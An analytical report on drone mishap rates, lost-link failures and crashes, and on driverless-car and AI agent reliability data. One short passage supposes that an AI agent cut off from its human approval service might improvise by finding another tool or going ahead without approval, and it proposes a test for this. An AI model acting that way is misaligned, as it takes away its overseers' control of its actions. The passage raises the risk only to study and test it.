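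An experiment could separate the effects of control stations and crew training. Researchers would randomly assign crews to the old station or a new one, and to standard or extra training, and compare all four combinations. But mishaps are too rare to use as the outcome. Operators caused about 9 per 100,000 flight hours in 2004–06. A trial would need about 70 operator mishaps, or roughly a million flight hours, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that halved that rate. The whole Predator fleet flew about 135,000 hours in those three years.

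A simulator avoids this problem because researchers can stage the same emergency for every crew. They could repeat the unexpected climb of June 2016, or freeze a console with the levers out of line, and record how many crews notice the falling speed and how long they take. They could also test crews with 50 and 1,000 hours of experience on both the old and new stations. If the experienced crews failed almost as often on the old station but rarely on the new one, that would be strong evidence against the old design. If failures on both stations depended mostly on experience, training would be the better investment.

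## What happens when the control link fails?

Better training and a better console help only while the crew has a radio or satellite connection to the aircraft. An interruption of that connection is called a lost link. In 2014, The Washington Post's *War zones* reported that links were lost around the time of more than a quarter of the drone crashes it examined. Most lost links, though, last a few seconds and do no harm.

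### What the aircraft does on its own

The connection between crew and aircraft has two parts, and either can fail while the other still works. A command link carries the crew's instructions to the aircraft, and a return link sends back video and data about the aircraft's position and systems.

A drone can lose its satellite link if it banks too sharply or descends too fast. The link can also fail if the control station loses power or a cable to its antenna breaks. In September 2020, a Reaper lost its command link just after landing in Kuwait because another crew was trying to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command.

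The drone then follows a stored procedure. U.S. Air Force investigators described the Reaper's version after a crash in Japan in August 2023:

1. The flight computer waits a set time for the command link to return.
2. If the link stays down and the aircraft is below a preset altitude, it climbs on a preset heading, usually in line with the runway.
3. It then flies an emergency route that the crew stored in advance.
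4. If the link returns at any point, the procedure ends.

The emergency route usually has the drone fly in circles until the link returns and, as a last resort, go back to its launch base. Crews have to keep the route up to date. The Reaper crew in Nevada was updating its route in June 2016 when the unexpected climb began.

At cruising altitude a drone can usually wait for the link to return, because it has hours of fuel, an autopilot that can hold it level and nothing nearby to hit. An Air Force spokesperson told Inside Defense that a lost link does not necessarily mean a loss of control. Several pilots told investigators that they rarely got nervous until an outage had lasted more than a few minutes.

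In July 2008, a control station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan. When the power came back several minutes later, two of the drones were circling as programmed and the pilots regained control of them, but the third had disappeared.

Other drones have also failed to return. According to Air Combat Command's *Predator accident report released* (2005), a Predator crew rebooted both of its consoles after a computer fault in January 2005 and lost all contact with the aircraft, which ran out of fuel and crashed. In September 2009 an armed Reaper flew out of control across Afghanistan until U.S. fighters shot it down near the border with Tajikistan.

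### How often a lost link ended in a crash

The Washington Post used more than 50,000 pages of military records to count 418 major drone crashes from September 2001 to the end of 2013, of which 194 were Class A and 224 were Class B. The military withheld basic details of the Class B crashes, so the finding about lost links probably rests mostly on the Class A cases. A quarter of those would be about 49 crashes.

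That figure includes crashes in which another failure on the aircraft caused the loss of the link. A Predator that loses all electrical power also loses its link, and usually the transponder that broadcasts its position. One Predator vanished 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar in November 2009. Troops found the wreckage five weeks later, and investigators traced the crash to a short circuit in an alternator cable.

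The Department of Defense's 2002 roadmap gives a lower figure for communications, 11 percent. This seems to be a share of system failures, not crashes, because the Predator data behind it cover missions that crews cancelled or cut short. The breakdown also leaves out weather.

The roadmap also gives the average flying time between such failures. Dividing that time by the share of them attributed to communications gives a rough interval between communications failures.

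| Drone | Communications share | Flight hours per failure, all causes | Flight hours per communications failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, first model | 11% | 32.0 | about 290 |
| Predator, second model | 10% | 55.1 | about 550 |
| Pioneer, first model | 19% | 9.1 | about 50 |
| Pioneer, second model | 13% | 28.6 | about 220 |

The Predator's communications share hardly changed between the two models, but communications failures became about half as common per hour.

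The second Predator model had about 180 communications failures and 31 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours. If a quarter of those mishaps involved a lost link, there was about one such mishap for every 23 communications failures. This estimate is rough because the one-quarter share comes from a different set of years and drones, and some of the failures happened before take-off. The risk per lost link was probably much lower, since an outage of a few seconds seldom ends a mission.

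The Post gave only one figure for the share of crashes that involved a lost link, covering the whole period, so we don't know whether that share fell. The rate of such crashes probably did fall, because the Predator's overall rate of Class A mishaps fell from 13.7 per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 from 2009 on, by the Post's count. If a quarter of those mishaps involved a lost link in both periods, the rate of lost-link mishaps fell from about 3.4 to 1.2 per 100,000 hours.

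Link trouble still played a part in Predator crashes until the fleet retired:

- In March 2015 a Predator had an electrical short circuit and lost its return link, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*.
- A month later, signal problems and human error together caused a crash on take-off, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* reported.
- In February 2016 a crew with datalink trouble failed to carry out a checklist procedure, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released*.
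- In August 2017 a crew permanently lost contact with a Predator in normal flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.
- Two weeks later the same thing happened to another. Investigators could not determine what broke the link, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

### The Predator lost near Kandahar, March 2013

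The lightning crash of 29 March 2013 also involved a lost link. A crew in Fargo, North Dakota, was flying the armed Predator north-east of Kandahar. The forecast that day included showers, a few thunderstorms and light icing. Jaussi and Hoffmann reconstruct the flight from the accident board's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:35 | The Fargo crew takes over from the launch crew. |
| 08:00 | A weather technician warns of an approaching front and recommends leaving the area at 10:00. |
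| 09:45 | A base that expects an imminent attack asks for support. The crew and the technician agree to stay until 10:30 at the latest. |
| 09:56 | Lightning strikes the ground within 10 nautical miles of the aircraft. |
| 10:28 | The crew starts to leave. |
| 10:35 | The Predator flies into cloud. |
| 10:39 | The datalink ends. Radar data show the aircraft falling out of control. |

The board concluded that lightning had damaged the aircraft's electrical circuits, causing the loss of both the link and the aircraft. The manufacturer had seen similar damage in hardware from other Predators struck by lightning.

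A more reliable satellite link would not have prevented this crash, so calling it a link failure suggests the wrong fix. Weather better describes the cause, but the crew knew about the weather two and a half hours before the crash. If the crew had left at 10:00, the aircraft would have had a 28-minute head start and might have stayed clear of the cloud.

The board found no human factor, though Jaussi and Hoffmann note that such a decision could reflect "invulnerability", one of the hazardous attitudes the Federal Aviation Administration warns pilots about.

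The crew's decision can also be defended. They consulted the technician, agreed a limit and left two minutes before it. Leaving on time would have meant withdrawing support from people who expected an attack, to protect an aircraft that cost less than $4 million. Accepting that risk could have been right even though it ended badly. This defence is weakest after 09:56, when lightning provided fresh evidence of danger but the crew stayed for another 32 minutes.

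The crash would count differently in each main set of figures. The Post's method would include it among crashes with a lost link, the Pentagon's breakdown excluded weather, and a study based on the board's HFACS findings would record no human cause.

A drone that loses its control link can follow its emergency route only if it can still fly. In June 2011 a Predator north-east of Jalalabad was flying normally until lightning cut its satellite link. A few later bursts of data showed it falling out of control, and U.S. Air Force investigators presumed that it crashed before it could finish its emergency return to base. Lightning also brought down a Reaper that a crew had inadvertently flown into a thunderstorm in May 2015, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *MQ-9 Reaper accident report released*, and another Predator that October, according to Air Combat Command.

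### When the link came back

In the August 2023 Reaper crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, the lost-link procedure worked, but the link's return caused the stall. The pilot had planned an automatic landing but landed by hand because the aircraft was too high on the approach.

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Reaper lands normally and the pilot moves the throttle to idle. |
| 3 | The command link fails. The aircraft sets full power to take off again. |
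| 12 | The aircraft lifts off. |
| 18 | The link returns. Engine power drops to match the pilot's lever, which is still at idle. |
| 22 | The aircraft reaches its highest point and begins to sink. |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward but raises the nose too steeply, which deepens the stall. |
| 33 | The Reaper hits the runway. |

The loss came to $21.5 million. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed both the lost link and the crew. When a Reaper loses its link on landing, the launch crew's standard response is either to move the throttle to match what the aircraft is doing or to switch off the ground antenna so that the link can't return. Crews discuss this before every arrival. This crew saw the aircraft taking off again but didn't realise that the lost-link procedure had started. The pilot had 1,537 hours on the Reaper, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

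Maintenance workers had replaced an antenna cable on the aircraft ten days before the crash, and tests afterward found the replacement's connector damaged. The day before the crash, someone reported that the drone was losing its link in turns, but it passed its checks.

A lever in the wrong position had caused problems for crews before Kanoya. At Nogales in 2006 and in the Predator crash of March 2016, control passed to a second console whose lever was set wrongly. At Kanoya, control returned to the same console, with a similar result. In the 2016 case, the control station also failed to alert the crew that control was back, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Predator Crash Linked To Lost Datalink* (2017). All three crews' procedures depended on someone remembering a step or noticing a change during an emergency.

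### A mode that rarely gets practice

When a remotely flown aircraft loses its control link, it flies autonomously for a while. Some of this autonomous behaviour is used often, because short outages are common and circling at altitude is simple. Crews have planned to use a lost-link orbit to hand a Predator from one control station to another. Taking off again from a runway without a pilot's command is much rarer. In Kuwait in 2020, a Reaper attempted this, but it was already turning left and ran off the runway.

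Early in an aircraft's life, a fallback can also make it do things its crew has not yet tried. *Crash course* (Merlin, 2013), a NASA book on drone accidents, describes the second flight of the X-36, a small remotely piloted research jet, in 1997. About 10 miles out, the pilot's display froze and the aircraft went into its lost-link mode. The link kept returning briefly, and each time the data showed the X-36 banking more steeply than the team had ever flown it. The pilot eventually regained control and landed safely.

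Testing a fallback only on healthy aircraft in good weather can make it look far safer than it is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fleet loses its control link 1,000 times, and in 10 of those cases lightning or an electrical fault has also damaged the aircraft. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 times on a healthy aircraft and half the time on a damaged one, there would be about one crash in the 990 healthy cases and five in the 10 damaged ones. The Kandahar and Jalalabad crashes show why link loss and aircraft damage tend to happen together.

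### An AI agent cut off in the middle of a task

An AI agent can lose contact too, for example if the service it uses to ask a person for approval goes down halfway through a job. Its developer has to decide in advance whether it should stop, wait, try again or carry on. Unlike an aircraft, the agent can usually stop where it is, but stopping is less safe if it has moved only half of a company's records to a new system.

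When it loses its control link, a drone flies a route that its crew chose, while an AI agent without a fixed fallback may improvise, perhaps by finding another tool or going ahead without approval. Drone crash records also can't show how often agents would do this.

Kanoya suggests a test for agents. Developers could cut the connection at an awkward point in a task, change the situation before restoring the connection, and see whether the agent then acts on an outdated instruction.

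## Why did the improvement stall or reverse?

The Predator's mishap rate stopped falling about seven years before the Air Force retired it. From fiscal 2011 to 2017, its annual Class A rate stayed between 4.2 and 5.9 per 100,000 hours, although the fleet's cumulative flight hours roughly doubled to about 2 million. Air Force Times counted 271 Class A to C mishaps across all Air Force drones over the same seven years, about 39 a year, and also found no trend. The annual count ranged from 30 in 2013 to 49 in 2015.

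The flat stretch is weak evidence that improvement stalled. A million flight hours at five mishaps per 100,000 gives only about 50 mishaps, or about 25 in each half. The power-law curve for the Predator's whole career implies that the rate should have been about 15 percent lower in the second half of the stretch than in the first, which is too small a difference to detect with so few mishaps. The steep gains of the 2000s were over, but the Predator may have kept improving slowly.

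### Why the Predator levelled off

One explanation is the design of the Predator, which had a single piston engine and little backup when part of the drivetrain broke. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Propeller Failure Cited as Cause in Predator Crash* describes a crash near Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in which the system that changes the angle of the propeller blades failed and the crew misread the instruments.

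The type of engine and the number of backup systems probably matter more than the number of engines. The Reaper and the Global Hawk have one engine, like the Predator, but theirs are turbines. The Reaper's mishap rate in fiscal 2010–14 was about half the Predator's. The Global Hawk had a single Class A mishap between fiscal 2012 and 2017, while its flight hours almost tripled.

The Air Force was also moving its effort to the Reaper, whose yearly hours more than tripled between fiscal 2011 and 2017. Engineers have less reason to redesign parts for a fleet near retirement. If a new part takes three years to reach every aircraft and the fleet has five years left, the whole fleet will have the part for only two years. The Air Force was also short of pilots. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the shortage had led it to cut drone combat missions by 8 percent in 2015.

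But if this shift held the Predator back, it should have helped the Reaper, whose rate also showed no clear trend between 2010 and 2017. Ageing airframes don't fit the records well either. The Reaper's rate levelled off within about three years of the aircraft entering service, long before its airframes were old, and ageing should have raised the Predator's rate, which instead stayed level.

Wear could still have cancelled out gains elsewhere. Col. William Culver, then chief of the Air Force's aviation safety division, told Air Force Times that safety boards had studied hard landings and lost links and that both had become less common. If those mishaps declined while the Predator's total did not, mishaps from some other cause must have increased, and worn parts are a plausible explanation. Yearly rates for each cause would show whether this happened, as they helped to show the shift towards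 operator error around 2004.

Design seems the best of these explanations, because it explains why two fleets' mishap rates flattened in the same years but at different levels. Once engineers had made the affordable fixes, each fleet was left with the failures its basic design allowed.

### The Reaper's generators

The Reaper's mishap rate rose from 2.2 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2014 to 5.5 in fiscal 2015. The suspected cause was the starter-generator, which starts the engine and then uses it to generate electricity. If it fails in flight, the drone runs on batteries, and when those run out, the crew loses the link and control of the aircraft.

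Engadget's *Air Force drones had a record number of crashes last year* (2016) reports that investigators blamed electrical problems from a faulty starter-generator, among other "manufacturing quality issues". Air Force Times counted at least seven Reapers that crashed and were total losses after their generators failed, from about 2013 to 2016.

Those seven generator crashes explain only part of the jump, because they were spread over about four years. The Reaper had 11 Class A mishaps in fiscal 2015. The generator failures would account for nearly all of the increase only if all seven had happened that year, since the other four mishaps would put the rate at 2.0, close to the year before. Chance or other faults must have caused some of the increase.

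The size of the surge also depends on who counted. The Washington Post found that 20 Air Force drones were destroyed or badly damaged in 2015, more than twice as many as in 2014. Half of the 20 were Reapers. The Safety Center's count, which Air & Space Forces Magazine published, rose by only a third, from 12 Class A drone mishaps in fiscal 2014 to 16 in fiscal 2015. Some of the gap is probably because the two counts cover different periods, since the fiscal year ends on 30 September. Maj. Gen. Andrew Mueller, then the Air Force's safety chief, warned against reading much into a change from one year to the next.

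Outsiders could not have followed the surge from official announcements. The Washington Times reported that the Pentagon had publicly disclosed only half of the 20 accidents, although Pentagon policy requires disclosure of all major aircraft mishaps.

The Air Force responded by fitting Reapers with an alternator that could power the aircraft for a while if the generator stopped. It also began buying a newer version, the Block 5, with a new generator and a backup. The alternator did not prevent generator failures, but it gave crews a chance to bring the aircraft home after one.

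The problem seemed to have gone by fiscal 2017, when none of the Safety Center's one-line mishap descriptions mentioned the generator. But Culver pointed out that those descriptions list many different faults as "lost link", which could hide a remaining generator failure. The overall mishap rate is better evidence that the repair worked. It fell to about 2.1 in fiscal 2016 and was no higher in fiscal 2017, at 1.4 in the first published count and 2.1 in the revised one.

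The Reaper fleet had flown about 313,000 hours by the end of fiscal 2012, shortly before these failures began. Poor manufacturing would explain why they appeared so late, since a new batch of parts may have defects that earlier batches did not. The fleet's earlier flight hours were therefore weak evidence of how reliable its newly received generators would be.

### The rise to fiscal 2023

After the generator repairs, the Reaper's mishap rate fell to 0.6 in fiscal 2018, then climbed to 1.8 by fiscal 2021. Given the hours the fleet flew, that is a rise from about two mishaps a year to five or six. Chance would often produce a rise this large even if nothing about the aircraft or crews had changed.

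The combined mishap rate for all Air Force drones was 1.96 in fiscal 2021, the highest since 2017, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022). The rate for crewed aircraft fell to 0.94 that year, so the drones' increase was not part of a general decline in Air Force safety. By fiscal 2023 both rates had risen, with the drone rate reaching 2.91.

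The 2023 drone figure is based on nine Class A mishaps, compared with an average of five a year over the previous five years. If the true average had stayed at five, nine or more would occur by chance in about one year in fifteen. Safety probably did deteriorate, but by much less than it improved in the 2000s.

No single part explains the 2023 losses, whereas the generator partly explains those of 2015. Six Reapers were destroyed in 2023, and Air Force Times listed engine failures, electrical failures and loss of control among the reasons. Investigators blamed one of the year's crashes on an inexperienced pilot's errors and an overbearing supervisor who made them worse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. That Reaper, flown by an Air National Guard crew in Ohio, crashed into the sea in the Middle East on 3 September, a loss of $26.1 million.

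Four days later a Reaper's spinning propeller killed a contractor during a ground test. Investigators found that she had received incorrect training on taking readings with the engine running, and that the team was rushing because of delays. A death makes an accident Class A, but the Air Force leaves ground accidents out of its rates per flight hour, so this one would not have raised the 2023 rate.

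The Reaper that came down in the Mediterranean in December 2024 had lost the coupling between its engine and propeller. General Atomics reported that the most likely cause was a spiral retaining ring, a coil of metal that holds parts in place. U.S. Air Force investigators could not confirm this because nobody could recover the wreck. The aircraft's tail number shows that the Air Force ordered it in fiscal 2013, so it was probably about ten years old.

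The Reaper lost in August 2025 crashed after a chafed wire shut off its fuel. White reported that it had received a new engine as part of a scheduled overhaul at 3,000 hours. Worn wires and failed rings are faults one would expect in an older fleet, but two crashes can't show that ageing was to blame, and a ring can also fail because it was badly made or fitted.

Each loss has also become more expensive. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2024) valued a Reaper that crashed off Africa in May 2023 at $21.8 million, while the Predator lost near Kandahar in 2013 cost less than $4 million. For every 100,000 flight hours, the Predator's rate of about five mishaps implies losses of at most $20 million, and the 2023 drone rate of 2.91 implies about $60 million in lost Reapers. Crashes therefore cost more per hour even though they happened less often.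 These figures are rough, since a few Class A mishaps leave a repairable aircraft and some of the increase is inflation.

### Few mishaps and heavy losses in 2026

Accidents in crewed aircraft had been rising too. Across the U.S. military, the rate of Class A mishaps was 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, and the Marine Corps' rate had nearly tripled, according to the Associated Press's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The Pentagon responded on 15 January 2026 by setting up an Aviation Mishap Task Force to look for risks common to all the services. Its remit includes maintenance, training and the effect of Congress's stopgap budgets.

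Mishaps had already fallen by the time the task force was announced. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* counted 54 Class A mishaps across the military in 2024 and 39 in 2025, when the Air Force had its fewest in a decade. Preliminary Air Force figures to late May 2026 showed 11 mishaps and the lowest rate per 100,000 flight hours this decade. These totals cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. The task force's effect will be hard to judge, since some improvement was likely after a year as bad as 2024.

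During the same months, the Reaper fleet suffered the worst losses in its history. The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, including 45 Reapers, three MQ-1s and one Triton, a Navy surveillance drone. Since the Air Force no longer flies the MQ-1 Predator, the MQ-1s are probably the Army's Gray Eagles, a related aircraft.

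The total of 81 combines different kinds of events. It includes eight F-15 fighters that returned to service after light damage, three F-15s destroyed by friendly fire, and four helicopters that U.S. forces destroyed themselves during rescue operations. The list relies on public information, and The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026) noted omissions in the May version. The Reaper figure is probably too low by now, because it comes from a 13 August article in which officials said the military had lost "at least 45".

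At the end of fiscal 2025, the Air Force had 158 active Reapers and another 24 in the Air National Guard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. If nearly all of the 45 Reapers lost in the war belonged to the Air Force, it lost about a quarter of this fleet in under six months.

If the fleet kept up its fiscal 2018–21 pace of about 320,000 flight hours a year, it flew roughly 147,000 hours between 28 February and 13 August, and its 45 losses amount to about 30 per 100,000 hours. That would be ten times the drone mishap rate of fiscal 2023 and higher than the Reaper's rate in its first years of service. The real rate is probably higher, because the fleet has shrunk since 2021 and can't have flown as much.

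The Reapers that Iran shot down do not count as mishaps. The magazine's report on the task force lists 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed in 2026 up to late May, but even that figure must leave out most of the Reapers shot down, since the service had lost about two dozen to Iran by 12 May. Judged by its mishap rate, the Reaper was a mature aircraft in one of its better periods, but the generals responsible for the fleet were looking for ways to replace it.

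The cause was the Reaper's weakness against air defences. It was designed for undefended airspace, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). Planners had long understood this weakness, but they shelved one replacement programme in 2012, and a request to industry in 2020 led to no purchase.

Combat losses may also affect the mishap rate later. The Reaper production line is closed, and restarting it would take General Atomics two to three years, according to the Congressional Research Service report that Stassis describes. If the Air Force flies the same missions with a smaller fleet, each remaining aircraft will build up hours faster, and few new ones will arrive to lower the average age.

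### How a good record stops applying

A fleet's total flight hours can overstate how much is known about old aircraft. A hundred drones that have each flown 1,000 hours have a combined record of 100,000 hours, but it contains no information about a wire that chafes through after 3,000 hours, because no aircraft has flown that long. Such a fault appears only when the oldest aircraft reach that age, and the others may develop it later as they age.

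A part that every aircraft shares creates a different problem, common-cause failure, in which one defect makes many aircraft fail in the same way. Suppose a fleet normally has two mishaps per 100,000 hours, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a bad batch of some shared part triples the rate. The first five years will more likely than not pass without a bad batch, and a forecaster would then estimate a rate of two. But the chance of at least one bad year in the next ten is 65 percent. The usual error ranges leave out this risk because they are calculated as if mishaps were independent. The chance calculations for the Reaper's 2015 and 2023 figures have the same weakness.

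A change in where the aircraft fly can matter more than either. If 5 percent of a fleet's hours move to a place where losses are a hundred times as frequent, the overall loss rate rises about sixfold, from two per 100,000 hours to 12, even if no aircraft develops a new fault. The loss rate from hours flown elsewhere is still a good guide to the other 95 percent of the flying.

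## How do failure rates of fielded AI systems change with use?

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the nearest equivalent to the Air Force's mishap tables. In the United States, their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and one operator, the taxi company Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven. AI agents have no comparable record, so most of what researchers know about their failures comes from tests.

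### Waymo's crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes involving any injury per million miles, regardless of fault, and estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The software does the driving, but it can request information from a remote worker in a confusing situation.

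The 0.67 rate is cumulative, so it can hide a recent change. Waymo's figures to December 2025 and to March 2026 let us examine shorter periods. Multiplying each city's rate by its mileage gives 122 injury crashes by December, 156 by March and 183 by June. The table uses these counts to calculate a separate rate for the first half of 2026.

| Area | Miles by June 2026 (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, to December 2025 | Injury crashes per million miles, January–June 2026 | Human drivers |
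|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | – | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 3.77 |

Waymo added Atlanta to the data in 2026, so Atlanta's figure covers all of its miles.

Waymo's injury crash rate fell in all four cities that had an earlier record. The overall drop is small, though, and a drop at least this large would have occurred by chance about one time in six if the true rate had stayed constant. Waymo's cars had 61 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, compared with about 35 if their crashes had followed a power law with the drones' exponent of about 0.55.

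The rate of crashes in which an airbag opened rose instead, from 0.28 per million miles up to December 2025 to about 0.32 afterwards, which chance could also explain. A worked example on Waymo's site gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By Waymo's later figures, the count grew by only 14 over the next 100 million miles and by 32 over the 100 million after that. This could reflect a sudden improvement and then a relapse, but a change in how Waymo counts these crashes seems as likely.

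New cities make the trend harder to read, because some are more dangerous than others. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same places partly corrects for this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo researchers, which found that Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 7.1 million miles. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* reported 73 percent fewer at about 22 million miles. The figure was 82 percent at both 171 million and 271 million miles. Waymo changed its method of estimating the human rate along the way, so a difference of a few points means little. Waymo's injury crash rate relative to human drivers has hardly changed since the first 7 million miles.

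Serious injuries seem to show steadier progress, though the latest gain could be due to chance. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 percent reduction compared with human drivers at 56.7 million miles. The reduction reached 92 percent in December 2025 and 95 percent in June 2026. The last two figures both imply a total of three serious crashes, and the percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a fourth. At the earlier rate they would have had about two more, with about a one-in-six chance of having none. Waymo also doesn't count a crash until it has the police report, so the total may rise.

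A failure rate that starts low has less room to fall. Waymo checks each new software release against safety criteria before using it without a human driver, so engineers found many faults before the public count began. The A-7 attack jet may be a similar case, because the Navy flew it before the Air Force did.

The published figures also pool every version of the software and the cars, so a new release could be worse than the last one without visibly changing the total. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing a new car model with a specialist on board. The safety comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it is weaker evidence about driving in a Denver winter or on a freeway.

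### Claims, crash reports and other companies

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on Waymo's crash classifications. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Property damage claims fell from 24 to 12 percent of the human rate, which suggests real improvement. But the first sample was small, and Waymo's researchers took part in the work.

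Other analysts have used the reports that companies file with NHTSA, which give a much higher rate because they include minor bumps. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million Waymo miles in four cities, roughly eight times the injury rate. The range is wide because NHTSA's reports don't include mileage, which the paper interpolated from Waymo's announcements.

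Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked at automated vehicles from all companies together. NHTSA recorded 537 incidents involving these vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles even though the count nearly doubled.

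The 2025 mileage is the least certain figure because an industry association's count, 145 million miles in total, runs only through May 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues had to guess the rest from Waymo's market share. But the decline does not depend on that guess. If every company except Waymo had stopped driving in May 2025, the year's total would still have been about 131 million miles and the rate about 7.8.

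It is hard to say what caused the clearest decline in the driverless car data. Waymo drove a growing share of the miles, so the average could have fallen without any company improving, just as a new drone model could raise the average for two fleets. NHTSA also amended its reporting order in 2025, which may have affected the count.

### Road tests in California

Older records from California cover the period when companies were still testing and had to report each disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode during a test. The number of disengagements depends partly on how cautious the test drivers are, but disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a trend shows up sooner.

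Min, Hong, King and Meeker (2022) fitted reliability-growth models to these records, using each car's disengagement dates and mileage. They compared three standard curves with a flexible one that only had to be monotonic. According to Pan and colleagues, the models showed reliability growth for some manufacturers but not all.

Pan and colleagues then ran a simpler analysis of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company they assumed that the expected number of disengagements in month t was

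miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β sets how fast it changes. Each month multiplies the rate per mile by e^β. This β differs from the drones' growth exponent because it measures change with calendar time instead of miles, so 0 means no change and a negative value means improvement. The last column below compounds the monthly change over a year.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Change over a year |
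|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −22% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −58% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −83% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | +10% |

Only Cruise and Pony AI improved by more than chance would explain. Waymo's decline was almost statistically significant under the usual assumption that events occur independently. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as that assumption predicts, and once Pan and colleagues widened the error range to account for this, the decline could have been zero. Pony AI's counts were even more uneven, but its rate fell steeply enough that the decline was still significant.

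Waymo had the lowest rate and little room to improve, but Zoox had the highest rate and did not improve either, so a low rate can't fully explain a flat trend. Zoox had driven only about 98,000 miles, though, too few to measure a trend well. The four companies' trends all differed, even though they were testing similar technology under the same rules in the same state.

### Newer models and the reliability of AI agents

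The evidence for AI agents mostly compares one model with the next on fixed tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers:

- GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.
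- τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of data. They calculated twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated attempts go the same way. Robustness is whether the agent still performs well under these changes. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

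The measure of consistent outcomes is meant to be high when a user can predict whether an agent will succeed at a task. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the same request was phrased differently.

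The newer models did fail less often per task, because they solved many more of the tasks, and this is the closest equivalent to a falling mishap rate. Rabanser and colleagues designed most of their measures to be independent of that improvement. Accuracy measures how often an agent fails, but a user deciding when to check its work needs the other measures as well. The study used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and another could give different results.

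A model's release date doesn't measure how much it has been used. A model released in 2026 may fail less often than one from 2024 because its developer trained it with more data or computing power, and comparing the two doesn't show how much use contributed. That improvement resembles the change from the Predator to the Reaper more than the decline in mishap rates within either fleet.

### Agents that get worse with the same model

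An agent's failure rate can also rise while its model stays the same. Many agents keep a memory of earlier sessions, which grows and changes with use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that simulates 50 to 200 sessions, each with roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words of conversation, and tests the agent at intervals on facts from earlier sessions. In more than 400 runs with six models and ten memory systems, accuracy generally fell as the sessions accumulated.

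Zhu and colleagues separate four causes:

- Compression loses details when the agent summarises old conversations to save space.
- Interference happens when similar facts pile up, so the agent finds one client's budget when someone asks about another's.
- Revision errors occur when a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version.
- Maintenance losses follow an event such as swapping in a new model to manage the memory.

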